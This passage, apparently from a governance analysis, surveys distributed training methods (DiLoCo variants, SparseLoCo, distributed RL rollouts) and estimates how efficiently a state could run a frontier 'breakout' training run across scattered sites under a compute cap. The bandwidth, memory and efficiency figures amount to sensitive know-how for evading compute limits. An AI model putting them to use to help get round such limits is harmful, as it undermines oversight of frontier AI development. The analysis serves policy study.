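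The researchers chose H = 500 in experiments on models of up to 400 million parameters. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter. The sites don't share these averages, because sharing them would have tripled the traffic without significant improvement.

The method also tolerates lost messages. If a site's update fails to arrive, that site continues training from its own parameters and joins the next exchange. When the researchers dropped half of all updates at random, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.1%.

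In the two-site example, where each step takes ten seconds, the sites compute for 1,000 seconds between exchanges if H = 100. Moving the 16 terabits still takes 640 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, but the chips now compute for 61% of the time even if they wait for the whole exchange. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the interval during training. The method needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo used 100, and it produced a slightly better model.

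### Why merging gets harder with more sites

For the same total computation, DiLoCo's results worsen as H or the number of sites grows. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, compare this with a known problem in combining separately fine-tuned models. Each copy's changes work on their own, but some conflict when averaged.

Google researchers measured a related effect in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The changes from different sites were almost at right angles to one another. The average of M such changes is shorter than each one by a factor of √M, so with 22 sites it would be only about a fifth as long as a single site's change. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately, then combine them. This helped most with 16 sites, the largest number they tested.

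Horoi and colleagues use a different correction, which splits the combined change to each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong directions do not dominate. It narrowed the gap to synchronous training in tests with up to 128 workers, though the models had at most a billion parameters. Both corrections improve the merging, but the copies can still drift apart between exchanges, so the corrections reduce the harm from a large H without eliminating it.

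### Compressing the updates

Sites can also shrink what they send, for example by quantisation (using fewer bits per value), as DeepSeek did with its gradients. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) uses four bits per value, one for the sign and three for an exponent, which in effect rounds each change to a nearby power of two. The receiver adds the values up at 32 bits, as at DeepSeek. In the two-site example, sending four bits per value cuts the data exchanged from 16 terabits to 4 and the time taken from 640 seconds to 160.

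Four bits may be close to the limit for rounding alone. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a 2-billion-parameter model's validation loss (its prediction error on text not used in training) rose by 0.09% with four bits and by 32% with two.

Sparsification sends only the largest changes. Simply discarding the others harms the model, so Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, add error feedback. Their method, SparseLoCo, has each site keep whatever it didn't send and add it to the next round's change:

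- a = λ·e + Δ_m
- s = Q(Top-k(a))
- e ← a − s

Here s is what the site sends, e is the store of unsent changes, λ (0.95 in the tests) gradually shrinks old ones, Top-k picks the k largest values, and Q rounds them to two bits.

Suppose a site may send only one of two values per round. One changes by 0.9 every round and the other by 0.3. If we ignore rounding, the site sends the first value for three rounds while the second value's unsent change builds up in the store from 0.3 to 0.59 and then 0.86. In the fourth round it reaches 1.11, which is more than 0.9, so the site sends the second value instead. Small but persistent changes therefore still get sent, but later. The store also keeps what the two-bit rounding loses, which probably explains why SparseLoCo works at a precision that ruined Google's model.

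SparseLoCo leaves out DiLoCo's outer momentum because its store already carries past changes forward, much as momentum does. Using both made the results much worse.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with H = 30. Each participant sent 64 values from every block of 4,096. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, for a total of 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

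The table applies these methods to the trillion-parameter example over a 25 Gbit/s link, assuming that the chips wait for every exchange.

| Method | Computing between exchanges | Data each way | Exchange time | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 16 bits | 10 s | 16 Tbit | 640 s | 1.5% |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 16 bits | 1,000 s | 16 Tbit | 640 s | 61% |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 1,000 s | 4 Tbit | 160 s | 86% |
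| SparseLoCo, H = 100 | 1,000 s | 0.22 Tbit | 9 s | 99% |

The last column counts only waiting, so it would equal the efficiency factor only if rare exchanges and compression cost the model nothing.

SparseLoCo's advantage shrinks as sites are added. Sites select different values to send, so their messages can't be combined in transit into a single message of the same size, and each site must receive every other site's message. With 22 sites, each would receive about 4.6 terabits per round. A 4-bit all-reduce would take about 7.6 terabits, so sparsification would save about 40% of the traffic instead of about 95%.

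### Streaming DiLoCo

In plain DiLoCo, the link is idle for most of a round and then carries the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanging them at different steps. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 local steps between exchanges and the total traffic stays the same, but the largest single transfer is half the size.

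The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A site sends its change, takes τ more steps and then merges the updated fragment into its own:

θ_local ← μ·θ_local + (1 − μ)·θ_shared

If μ is 0.5, the site averages the two versions, and if μ is 0, it discards the steps it took on that fragment in the meantime. Douillard and colleagues found little harm from overlaps of up to ten steps, but advise at most five because longer overlaps saved hardly any more time.

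Overlapping the exchange with training seems to be stable only when the model is sent in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a five-step overlap on the whole of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and training broke down after 500 to 900 steps. A five-step overlap would also save little time on a slow link, hiding only 50 seconds of the 640-second exchange in the two-site example.

When the model is sent in fragments, overlapping transfers with computation can hide nearly all the communication time. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 25 equal fragments and the sites exchange one every four steps, at 4 bits per value. Each fragment is 160 gigabits, which takes 6.4 seconds to send at 25 Gbit/s, less than a single step. A 4 Gbit/s link would take 40 seconds, or four steps, finishing just as the next fragment is due. Synchronous training needed about 32 Tbit/s, 8,000 times as much,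 to keep waiting below 5%. A factor of 100 comes from exchanging each fragment every 100 steps instead of every step, and a factor of 4 comes from quantisation. The remaining factor of 20 comes from using the link all the time instead of a twentieth of the time.

The 22-site breakout run described earlier, with 1.8 million H100-equivalents and a 4-trillion-parameter model, would benefit as much. With H = 100 and six-second steps, the sites have ten minutes to move each full set of changes around the ring. That takes about 100 Gbit/s per link at 16 bits per value, or about 25 Gbit/s at 4 bits. At 100 Gbit/s, the synchronous version had an efficiency factor of 0.01. A state could rent that much capacity on existing cables, so it might need to install few, if any, links before starting.

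### Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo both assume all sites work at about the same speed. If one site is slow or fails, the others wait for it at the next exchange. Streaming DiLoCo can allow a slower site a few extra steps to take in an update, but a state with several kinds of chips may need more.

In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, each site, or learner, trains continuously without waiting, while a central program called the syncer merges the learners' updates. The syncer holds the shared parameters and the outer momentum. It runs on ordinary processors and is divided into one part for each learner.

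1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The quorum can be as low as one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for others. This is the grace window.
4. It fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges their changes and applies the outer update.
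5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own versions when it arrives.

In the tests, the model had 24 fragments and H was 24, so one fragment was due at every step. The overlap was two steps, or 20 seconds with ten-second steps. If reaching the quorum takes one second and the exchange takes seven, the syncer can use most of the remaining 12 seconds as a grace window. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the syncer usually merged one learner's work at a time, and the model got worse.

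The syncer weights each learner's change by

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken).

A site that runs at half speed with the usual batch size takes half as many steps, and its changes get half the usual weight. If it instead halves its batch size and takes the usual number of steps, its changes get a quarter of the usual weight because they come from noisier gradients.

This formula gives very small sites almost no influence. In the trillion-parameter example, a room of 512 H100s has 1/117 of the computing power of a 60,000-chip site. If it cut its batch size to keep pace, its weight would be (1/117)², or about 1/14,000. Another formula could give the room's changes more weight, but they are so noisy that this could harm the model. As in synchronous training, there is little reason to include small rooms.

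A learner that stops briefly can resume with slightly outdated parameters and catch up as new fragments arrive. After a long failure, it has to copy the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages from a healthy site. For a trillion-parameter model at 32 bits per number, this copy is 96 terabits and takes 64 minutes at 25 Gbit/s. Google allows a recovery at most H steps, to limit how outdated the copy can be. With H = 100, the limit is 1,000 seconds, so the copy would need a 96 Gbit/s link. Recovering a failed site can therefore require far more bandwidth than training, and a state that sized its links only for training would have to accept longer or less reliable recoveries.

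### Memory, and splitting the layers

In all these methods, every site must hold at least one full copy of the model. According to the Streaming DiLoCo paper, synchronous training stores three numbers per parameter: the parameter itself and AdamW's two averages. DiLoCo also stores the parameter's last shared value and the outer momentum, for a total of five numbers, or 67% more. At 32 bits each, the two extra numbers take 8 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Adding this to the 16 terabytes assumed earlier for training such a model would raise the minimum from 200 H100s per site to 300.

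Sites can avoid most of this increase by keeping the extra numbers in the servers' ordinary memory except during an exchange. Streaming DiLoCo needs them for only one fragment at a time. Douillard and colleagues calculate that holding one fragment's numbers adds about 2% to the GPU memory needed for a 100-billion-parameter model. SparseLoCo also stores unsent changes, which participants in the Covenant-72B run moved in and out of GPU memory in the same way. A single server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs was enough to take part in that run.

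Sites too small to hold a full copy of the model could split its layers between them in a pipeline. But then no site can take a training step alone, so they can't save traffic by exchanging data rarely and can only compress the activations that pass between them. This is harder than compressing parameter changes, because an error in one site's activations passes through all the later layers and back into the gradients, as *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains. *ResBM* (2026) estimates that pipelines over 1 Gbit/s internet connections need roughly 300-fold compression, and proposes building narrow points into the model so that less data has to pass between sites.

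Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model as a pipeline after compressing the activations by up to 100 times. That much compression would not be enough for the trillion-parameter example on a 25 Gbit/s link. A dense model of that size with 100 layers would represent each token by about 29,000 numbers, so a batch of 100 million tokens would send about 46 terabits each way across the boundary at every step. With 100-fold compression, this would take 18 seconds at 25 Gbit/s and less than half a second at 1 Tbit/s, compared with ten seconds of computing.

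Splitting layers therefore suits small sites that are close together and linked by good fibre. Several computing centres in one city could split one copy of the model among them and act as a single DiLoCo site, exchanging updates with distant cities over a much slower link.

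## How much efficiency is lost in practice

Scattering the chips can waste computing power in three ways. Chips sit idle while they wait for the network or for slower sites, the model learns less from each operation, and failures waste more time than they would in one building. These losses compound, so a run that loses 5% in each way is about 86% efficient (0.95³). Most published results measure only one of these losses, and a reported efficiency of 95% usually accounts only for idle time.

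In synchronous training, only waiting and failures reduce efficiency. Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometres lost 4% to waiting, and a state with enough fibre could aim for a similar figure. Low-communication training is subject to all three losses.

### Waiting for the network and for slower chips

Lidin and colleagues kept chips busy 94.5% of the time while training Covenant-72B over slow internet connections. The run had up to 20 participants at a time, most with a single server of eight B200 GPUs, on links limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. Participants alternated 20 minutes of computing with 70 seconds of exchanging updates. An earlier internet run, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, used DiLoCo with 8-bit values. It needed 8.3 minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of computing, so its chips were busy 82% of the time. Covenant-72B was seven times larger,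 but its updates were far more compressed.

Google almost eliminated the waiting when it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Each step took about as long with eight learners spread over those regions as with all eight in one data centre. Google also reports that the run was over 20 times faster than synchronous training on the same links, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved bandwidth for the synchronous version.

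Distance hardly matters to this kind of training. Light takes about 0.05 seconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through fibre, while Covenant's participants computed for 20 minutes between exchanges.

Efficiency also falls when chips run at different speeds, because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. In *GeoMesh*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with DiLoCo on four kinds of GPU, over simulated internet links of less than 1 Gbit/s. Every GPU spent 65.8% of its time exchanging data, and the fastest, an H100, spent another 20.9% waiting for slower ones. The researchers cut the time needed to reach a given quality by 67–70% by giving faster GPUs larger batches and more local steps, sending one bit per value instead of 32, and changing the inner optimiser.

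Google tested eight learners on two generations of TPU. Their speeds differed by 18%, and the researchers then added further variation. When every exchange waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and a grace window, that rose to 100%, and the model's benchmark scores stayed about the same. China's mixed stock of Huawei and Nvidia chips would need a method like this, though the differences between those chips may be larger than those between the two TPU generations.

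### Learning less from each operation

The best measurements of the learning loss come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight copies of the model, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. The researchers trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each case. They then used trends fitted to these results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

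They report the results as validation loss, which has to be converted into computation to give an efficiency factor.

1. In the ordinary runs, loss fell roughly as N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters.
2. The data grew in proportion to the model, so total computation C grew as N². Loss therefore fell as C^−0.0477.
3. To lower its loss by 1%, a run needs 1.01^(1/0.0477) times the computation, or about 23% more.

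A small difference in loss therefore represents a lot of computation. With 2.4 billion parameters and eight copies of the model, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.351, against 2.326 for ordinary training. That is only 1.1% higher, but ordinary training could have reached 2.351 with about 80% of the computation. The table gives this ratio, the learning part of η, for several cases.

| Model parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
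|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 550 million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 billion | 1.04 | 0.94 | not tested |

Values above 1 mean that DiLoCo did better than ordinary training. DiLoCo with a single copy beat ordinary training at every model size, so its outer momentum seems to help even when there is nothing to merge. But a state with all its chips in one place could use outer momentum too. Measured against single-copy DiLoCo, the value for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and the value for four copies at 10 billion falls from 0.94 to 0.90.

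Charles and colleagues also varied the interval between exchanges from 1 to 300 steps. Exchanging at every step gave the worst results, presumably because the outer momentum doesn't suit such frequent updates. From 5 steps up, longer intervals raised the loss, but by less in larger models.

Google's later work on Decoupled DiLoCo is more encouraging. Eight learners matched conventional training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on 26, 72 and 141 billion tokens respectively. They also matched it on two mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. More data seemed to help. The 2-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on text benchmarks was 0.7 points below that of a conventionally trained model after 26 billion tokens, and 0.4 points above it after 1.3 trillion.

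These comparisons use benchmark scores, which are imprecise measures of learning loss. Increasing the training data tenfold, from 26 to 260 billion tokens, raised the conventional model's average text score by 6.7 points, and a further fivefold increase added 2.7. At those rates, making up a half-point shortfall would take between 19% and 35% more data, and scores vary by nearly half a point from run to run. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, three 5-billion-parameter models that should have been about equally good scored 23.8, 35.4 and 28.7 after the same further training. Google's results therefore rule out a large learning loss with eight learners, but not a loss of 10% or 20%.

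Covenant-72B's scores are even harder to interpret. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, slightly above two centrally trained models of similar size, LLM360 K2 (65.5%) and Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below K2 (82.9%) and Llama 2 (84.3%). Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much data, but it dates from 2023, and Covenant's developers could use a better-filtered dataset. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. The scores show that training over the internet can produce a competent large model, but not how much computation the method wasted.

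### Why more sites hurt and larger models suffer less

Researchers normally keep the total batch size fixed when they add sites, so each of M sites gets 1/M of it. Horoi and colleagues divided a batch of 524,000 tokens among up to 128 workers, which left each with as little as about 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. With so little data, noise pushes each site in a different direction for dozens of steps, and much of the movement cancels out when the sites merge. Synchronous training averages out the noise at every step.

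The measured loss also rises faster with the number of copies than the fitted formula implies. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with two, four and eight copies ended with a loss 0.26%, 0.65% and 1.5% higher than with a single DiLoCo copy, so the gap more than doubled each time the number of copies doubled.

The reason larger models are affected less isn't settled, but the fitted trends suggest two explanations. First, larger models use lower learning rates. By Charles and colleagues' formula, the best rate for a model ten times larger is about 7.6 times lower. By Stich's limit for local SGD, a lower rate should keep the copies closer together between exchanges. Second, a model ten times larger trains for about 3.4 times as many steps, so 30 steps between exchanges are a smaller part of the run.

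Better merging also helps. Horoi and colleagues found that their correction improved most on plain DiLoCo when there were many workers. With 32 or more workers, combining it with the Muon optimiser gave the lowest loss of any method they tried. Letting sites work at their own pace reduces efficiency if done carelessly. In the GeoMesh tests, an older asynchronous method ended with 11.7% higher perplexity than DiLoCo after training on the same amount of data. By the conversion above, that is equivalent to wasting about half of the computation.

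### Failures

A large synchronous run stops often because a failure in any one chip can halt it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that synchronous training on about 100,000 GPUs at Meta was inefficient because failures were frequent and recovery was slow.

Google simulated training at larger scales and measured goodput, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training steps. If each chip fails once a year, a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

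| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One synchronous run that stops for every failure | 72% | 27% |
| One synchronous run that continues without the failed part | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% |

Google's announcement compares its 88% with the 27%, but the 58% is a fairer baseline because Google already has software that lets a run continue without the failed part. The researchers assumed a failure rate that they call aggressive, and they simulated the failures rather than running a million chips.

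By one rule of thumb, a run split into M learners loses about the same share of its time to failures as a single synchronous run with 1/M as many chips. With 1.8 million chips spread across 22 sites, and each site treated as one learner, the loss would therefore be roughly 6%, about the same as for a single cluster of 82,000 chips. A single synchronous run on all 1.8 million chips would lose around half of its time.

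The benefit comes from dividing the run into learners, which an engineer can do just as well inside one building, so it does not mean that scattering chips raises η above 1. Scattering adds only link failures and slower recoveries, which DiLoCo tolerates fairly well.

The same flexibility would let a state add sites during a run. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners and at times raised the number to 16, for half of the computation in total. Training took 0.62 times as long, almost exactly what the added chips should achieve, and accuracy did not change noticeably. Synchronous training with the same extra chips took 0.80 times as long. A state could therefore start on its best-connected sites and add the rest later without losing much.

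### From small runs to a frontier run

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest published low-communication run whose computation can be calculated. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (six operations per parameter per token, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens). Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. A breakout run with 100 times GPT-4's training computation would need about 4,400 times as much as Covenant-72B. The controlled comparisons are even smaller. Google's largest, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/70,000 of the breakout run's computation.

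Epoch AI finds that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips for that this decade. A state that already owns the chips would not face that obstacle. Epoch AI also doesn't expect bandwidth to be the limit, so past runs were small mostly because of who attempted them.

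There are good reasons to expect the results to carry over. The learning loss with eight copies shrank with each increase in model size from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and with two copies it disappeared. DiLoCo also works well with larger batches. By the fitted formulas, the best total batch for a model with 2.4 billion parameters is about 2.5 times the usual size when training with two copies and 3.5 times when training with eight. Larger batches would help a state use more chips at once.

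A state would also have far better links than Covenant's participants. In the 22-site example, about 340 Gbit/s per link is enough to exchange 16-bit updates every 30 steps, the interval Charles and colleagues tested, so the state would not need extreme compression or very long intervals. Sites joined by good fibre can also train synchronously as one group, so the 22 sites might need only four to eight copies of the model rather than one each.

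The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the same scaling study. Its fitted curves imply that DiLoCo with four copies should overtake ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters. In the actual runs, the gap stopped shrinking, and DiLoCo was about 0.3% behind at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. This may be because the two largest models used predicted rather than tuned settings. The curves also predict that DiLoCo with eight copies should match ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but nobody has published that result.

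A fixed gap in loss also takes proportionally more computation to close as models grow, because the loss falls more slowly. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, lowering the loss by 1% took about 34% more computation, compared with 23% on the fitted curve. So if the gap stayed at 0.3%, closing it would take a larger percentage increase in computation at the frontier than in the experiments.

A frontier run could also lose time to unforeseen problems, because it would combine trillions of parameters, mixed chips, compression and rare exchanges, which developers have so far tested separately or on small models. Late in Covenant's training, progress stalled until the team lowered the outer learning rate. Diagnosing such a problem on 20 servers wastes little computing time, but a state using 1.8 million chips might lose a week of a four-week run. Experiments before the breakout could reduce this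 risk, and many of them could use models below the compute cap. The 10^24 FLOP cap discussed earlier would permit a run twice the size of Covenant-72B.

### Ranges for η

For two to eight large sites, an efficiency of 0.7 to 0.95 is defensible. The low end starts from 0.74, the eight-copy result at 2.4 billion parameters measured against the best single-cluster method, and assumes that efficiency doesn't improve with larger models. Losing another 5% to waiting and 3% to link failures gives 0.68. The high end assumes that the model learns as well as it would in one cluster, as happened with two copies at 10 billion parameters, and allows 5% for all other losses. Efficiency is probably near 0.9 for two to four sites with good links.

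The efficiency factor in the 22-site example could stay between about 0.7 and 0.9 if the state used fibre to join its sites into a few groups, or ran them all synchronously with at least one full fibre pair per link. With 22 separate copies of the model, the factor might be nearer 0.5.

The evidence is much weaker for hundreds of small sites. Epoch AI calculates from the scaling study that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting computation 1.5-fold. By the same rule, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as one cluster, and 300 sites would need three times as much. These factors could be too high, because the rule ignores the smaller losses in larger models, or too low, because the measured gap grew faster than the rule assumes. If chips also spend 18% of the time waiting, as in INTELLECT-1, and lose 5% to failures, η is about 0.25 for 300 sites.

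With better merging, larger models and nearby sites working in groups, the learning part might reach 0.7 and η might reach about 0.65. A range of 0.25 to 0.65 is therefore reasonable for hundreds of sites, as long as each site or local group can hold a full copy of the model.

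## Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

Those ranges apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. These attempts, called rollouts, don't depend on one another, so the chips that generate them can be far apart.

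### How the loop works

One common method, GRPO, runs as follows:

1. A central cluster, the trainer, sends the current weights to the rollout sites.
2. Each site generates several rollouts for every task it receives.
3. A program or another model scores each rollout, for instance by running tests on the code it contains.
4. The sites send the text and scores to the trainer.
5. The trainer compares each score with the others for the same task. It adjusts the parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the loop starts again.

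Only the trainer computes gradients, so only it needs a training fabric. The sites don't train their own copies, so there is nothing to merge, and the run avoids the learning loss that comes with DiLoCo. If a site fails, the trainer receives fewer rollouts.

Rollout sites also need less memory than training sites. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on 16 H100s, while training it requires at least 200.

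Tasks that use software tools also need ordinary processors to run the programs the model works with, but these can be located away from the AI chips. According to *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two engineers, a typical programming session has about 50 turns and lasts five to ten minutes. If distance added 50 milliseconds to each turn, the session would take 2.5 seconds longer.

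### The traffic for one small site

Suppose a trainer updates a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model every ten minutes, and one of its rollout sites is a room of 512 H100s with a 10 Gbit/s link. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens per second, the room produces about 307 million tokens between updates.

| Traffic | Direction | Terabits per ten minutes | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, at 16 bits | To the site | 16 | 27 minutes |
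| Changed weights only | To the site | 0.32 | 32 seconds |
| Text, with each token's probability | To the trainer | 0.02 | 2 seconds |
| Record of experts used | To the trainer | 2.4 | 4 minutes |

A full copy of the weights would arrive far too late, so developers send only the weights that have changed. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* describes updates that average 20.3 gibibytes, or 2% of a 1,024-gibibyte model. Each site rebuilds the new weights exactly, so this compression does not reduce accuracy.

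So few weights change because RL uses very low learning rates and sites store the weights at low precision. Suppose a weight is 0.01. In the usual 16-bit format, the next value it can take is about 0.00006 away. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the optimiser moves the weight by roughly 0.000001 per step, so it needs about 60 steps in one direction to reach the next value. If all weights behaved like this, about one in 60 (1.7%) would change at each step. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured a similar share, about 1–3% per step, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. A state that raised the learning rate to save time would have to send larger updates.

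Several other systems use the same idea. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports about 100 times less traffic, *AReaL-DTE* (2026) can pass updates between clusters through shared storage, and *NeMo-DCR* (October 2026) is designed for trillion-parameter models.

Mixture-of-experts models, unlike dense ones, can also require rollout sites to send a record of which experts processed each token. Small rounding differences between the rollout software and the training software can send a token to different experts, and the trainer would then adjust experts the rollout didn't use. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the coding company Cursor has its rollout sites report which experts they used for every token in every layer. With eight experts in each of 60 layers and two bytes per expert, the record takes 960 bytes per token, compared with about eight for the token and its probability.

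Even so, all the traffic easily fits on the link. The weight updates average 0.53 Gbit/s, while the two-site pretraining example exchanges 16 terabits every ten seconds, about 3,000 times as much. The trainer also needs to send each update only once, rather than to every site separately. Cursor's trainer uploaded each update to ordinary cloud storage, and the rollout clusters downloaded it from there.

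### Stale weights

If the trainer waited for rollouts and the sites waited for new weights, much of the hardware would sit idle. In asynchronous RL, both work continuously. The rollouts then come from an older version of the model, and the trainer learns from attempts that the current version might not make. The lag, measured in training steps, is roughly

(time to send the weights + time to generate and check the rollouts) ÷ time per training step.

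*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports all three times for a run over the public internet. Sending the weights took 14 minutes, collecting enough rollouts took another 29, and a training step took 21, so the lag was about two steps. In the researchers' earlier tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well with lags of up to four steps as with none. Epoch AI puts the usual lag at two to five steps. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI told Sequoia Capital that working asynchronously may lose a few percent, far less than leaving half the chips idle would.

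Developers accept most of this lag even in a single building, so little of it counts towards dispersal delay. In the example above, sending compressed weights adds only 0.05 steps to the lag, while a four-hour rollout would be 24 steps out of date wherever the chips were. Cursor limits the lag by loading new weights mid-rollout, so the later part comes from a fresher model. Much less evidence supports lags of dozens of steps than lags of two to five.

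### What distributed runs have achieved

The start-up Prime Intellect has trained three models in its INTELLECT series. INTELLECT-1 came from the pretraining run described earlier. For INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, the company applied RL to QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model, using more than 800 machines contributed by volunteers. The machines generated 4,096 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 256 tasks. Each broadcast sent 62 gigabytes of uncompressed weights at about 590 Mbit/s, and the trainer's chips were hardly ever idle.

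The model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, its 2025 score barely changed, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model did worse than QwQ-32B, though they say it is unclear whether the distributed method was the cause. Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already had extensive RL. They also found larger models less stable to train, and had to limit how strongly any single token in a failed rollout could change the model.

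INTELLECT-3 is larger, with 106 billion parameters. Prime Intellect trained it on 512 H200 GPUs, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, but Epoch AI describes the run as centralised, so it isn't evidence about training on scattered chips.

In the best controlled comparison, Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with rollout sites in up to four regions across three continents. Throughput came within 8.91% of that of a single data centre with a fast network.

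The largest distributed run with published details is Composer 2, from March 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor ran the trainer in one cluster and generated rollouts in several others, in the United States and Europe. A training step took 5 to 15 minutes, and new weights usually reached the other clusters in under a minute. When customer demand was low, Cursor also borrowed chips that normally served them. Some rollout services failed completely during the run without stopping it.

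Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, compared with 50.8 for Kimi K2.5. Part of that gain came from further pretraining on code, and Cursor hasn't published a comparison with a single-site run. But the run shows that distributed rollouts work for a model of nearly frontier size. The method's main limit is that it distributes only the rollouts. Federico Cassano, who led the research, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor could not spread the trainer itself around the world.

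### How much of the computing is rollouts

No leading developer appears to have published how it divides its computing between pretraining, RL and generated data, so the share that goes to RL and generated data has to be pieced together, but it has clearly grown. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from later stages of training. Cursor says that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, went into additional training and RL, with the rest going into the original Kimi K2.5. That figure includes further pretraining, and a company that gets its base model free will have an unusually high share. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that there is little public data on how RL scales.

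Counting operations understates RL's share of chip time, because chips are less busy when they generate text than when they train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15–35% in pretraining and 5–20% in RL, or as little as 1–10% in their appendix. If RL makes up a fifth of a run's operations and has half the utilisation of pretraining, it takes a third of the chip time.

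Only the rollouts are easy to scatter, and estimates of their share of the work in RL differ widely. INTELLECT-2 used 4.5 times as much computation for rollouts as for training, partly because it discarded every task on which all the attempts scored the same. In *MemComposer* (2026), which trained small models, rollouts and simulated environments took 69–91% of the time per step. Dzhulgakov says rollouts conventionally get two-thirds of the chips. Cassano thinks such figures mostly reflect poor software. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so with perfect efficiency rollouts would need only a third as many chips as the trainer, or a quarter of the total.

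Generated training data is even easier to scatter than rollouts, since a site can produce it for weeks without new weights. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 23% and 12% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generated data and unreleased models, but they don't give separate figures for these. Most experiments can also run at separate sites, and a state that copied known methods would need fewer of them.

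Rollouts and generated data together therefore probably take between a tenth and a half of the chip time of a frontier run. Call this share f. If scattered rollouts have an efficiency of 0.9, as in the *AuroraRL* tests, and all other work has an efficiency of η₀, the whole run has

η = 1 / (f/0.9 + (1 − f)/η₀).

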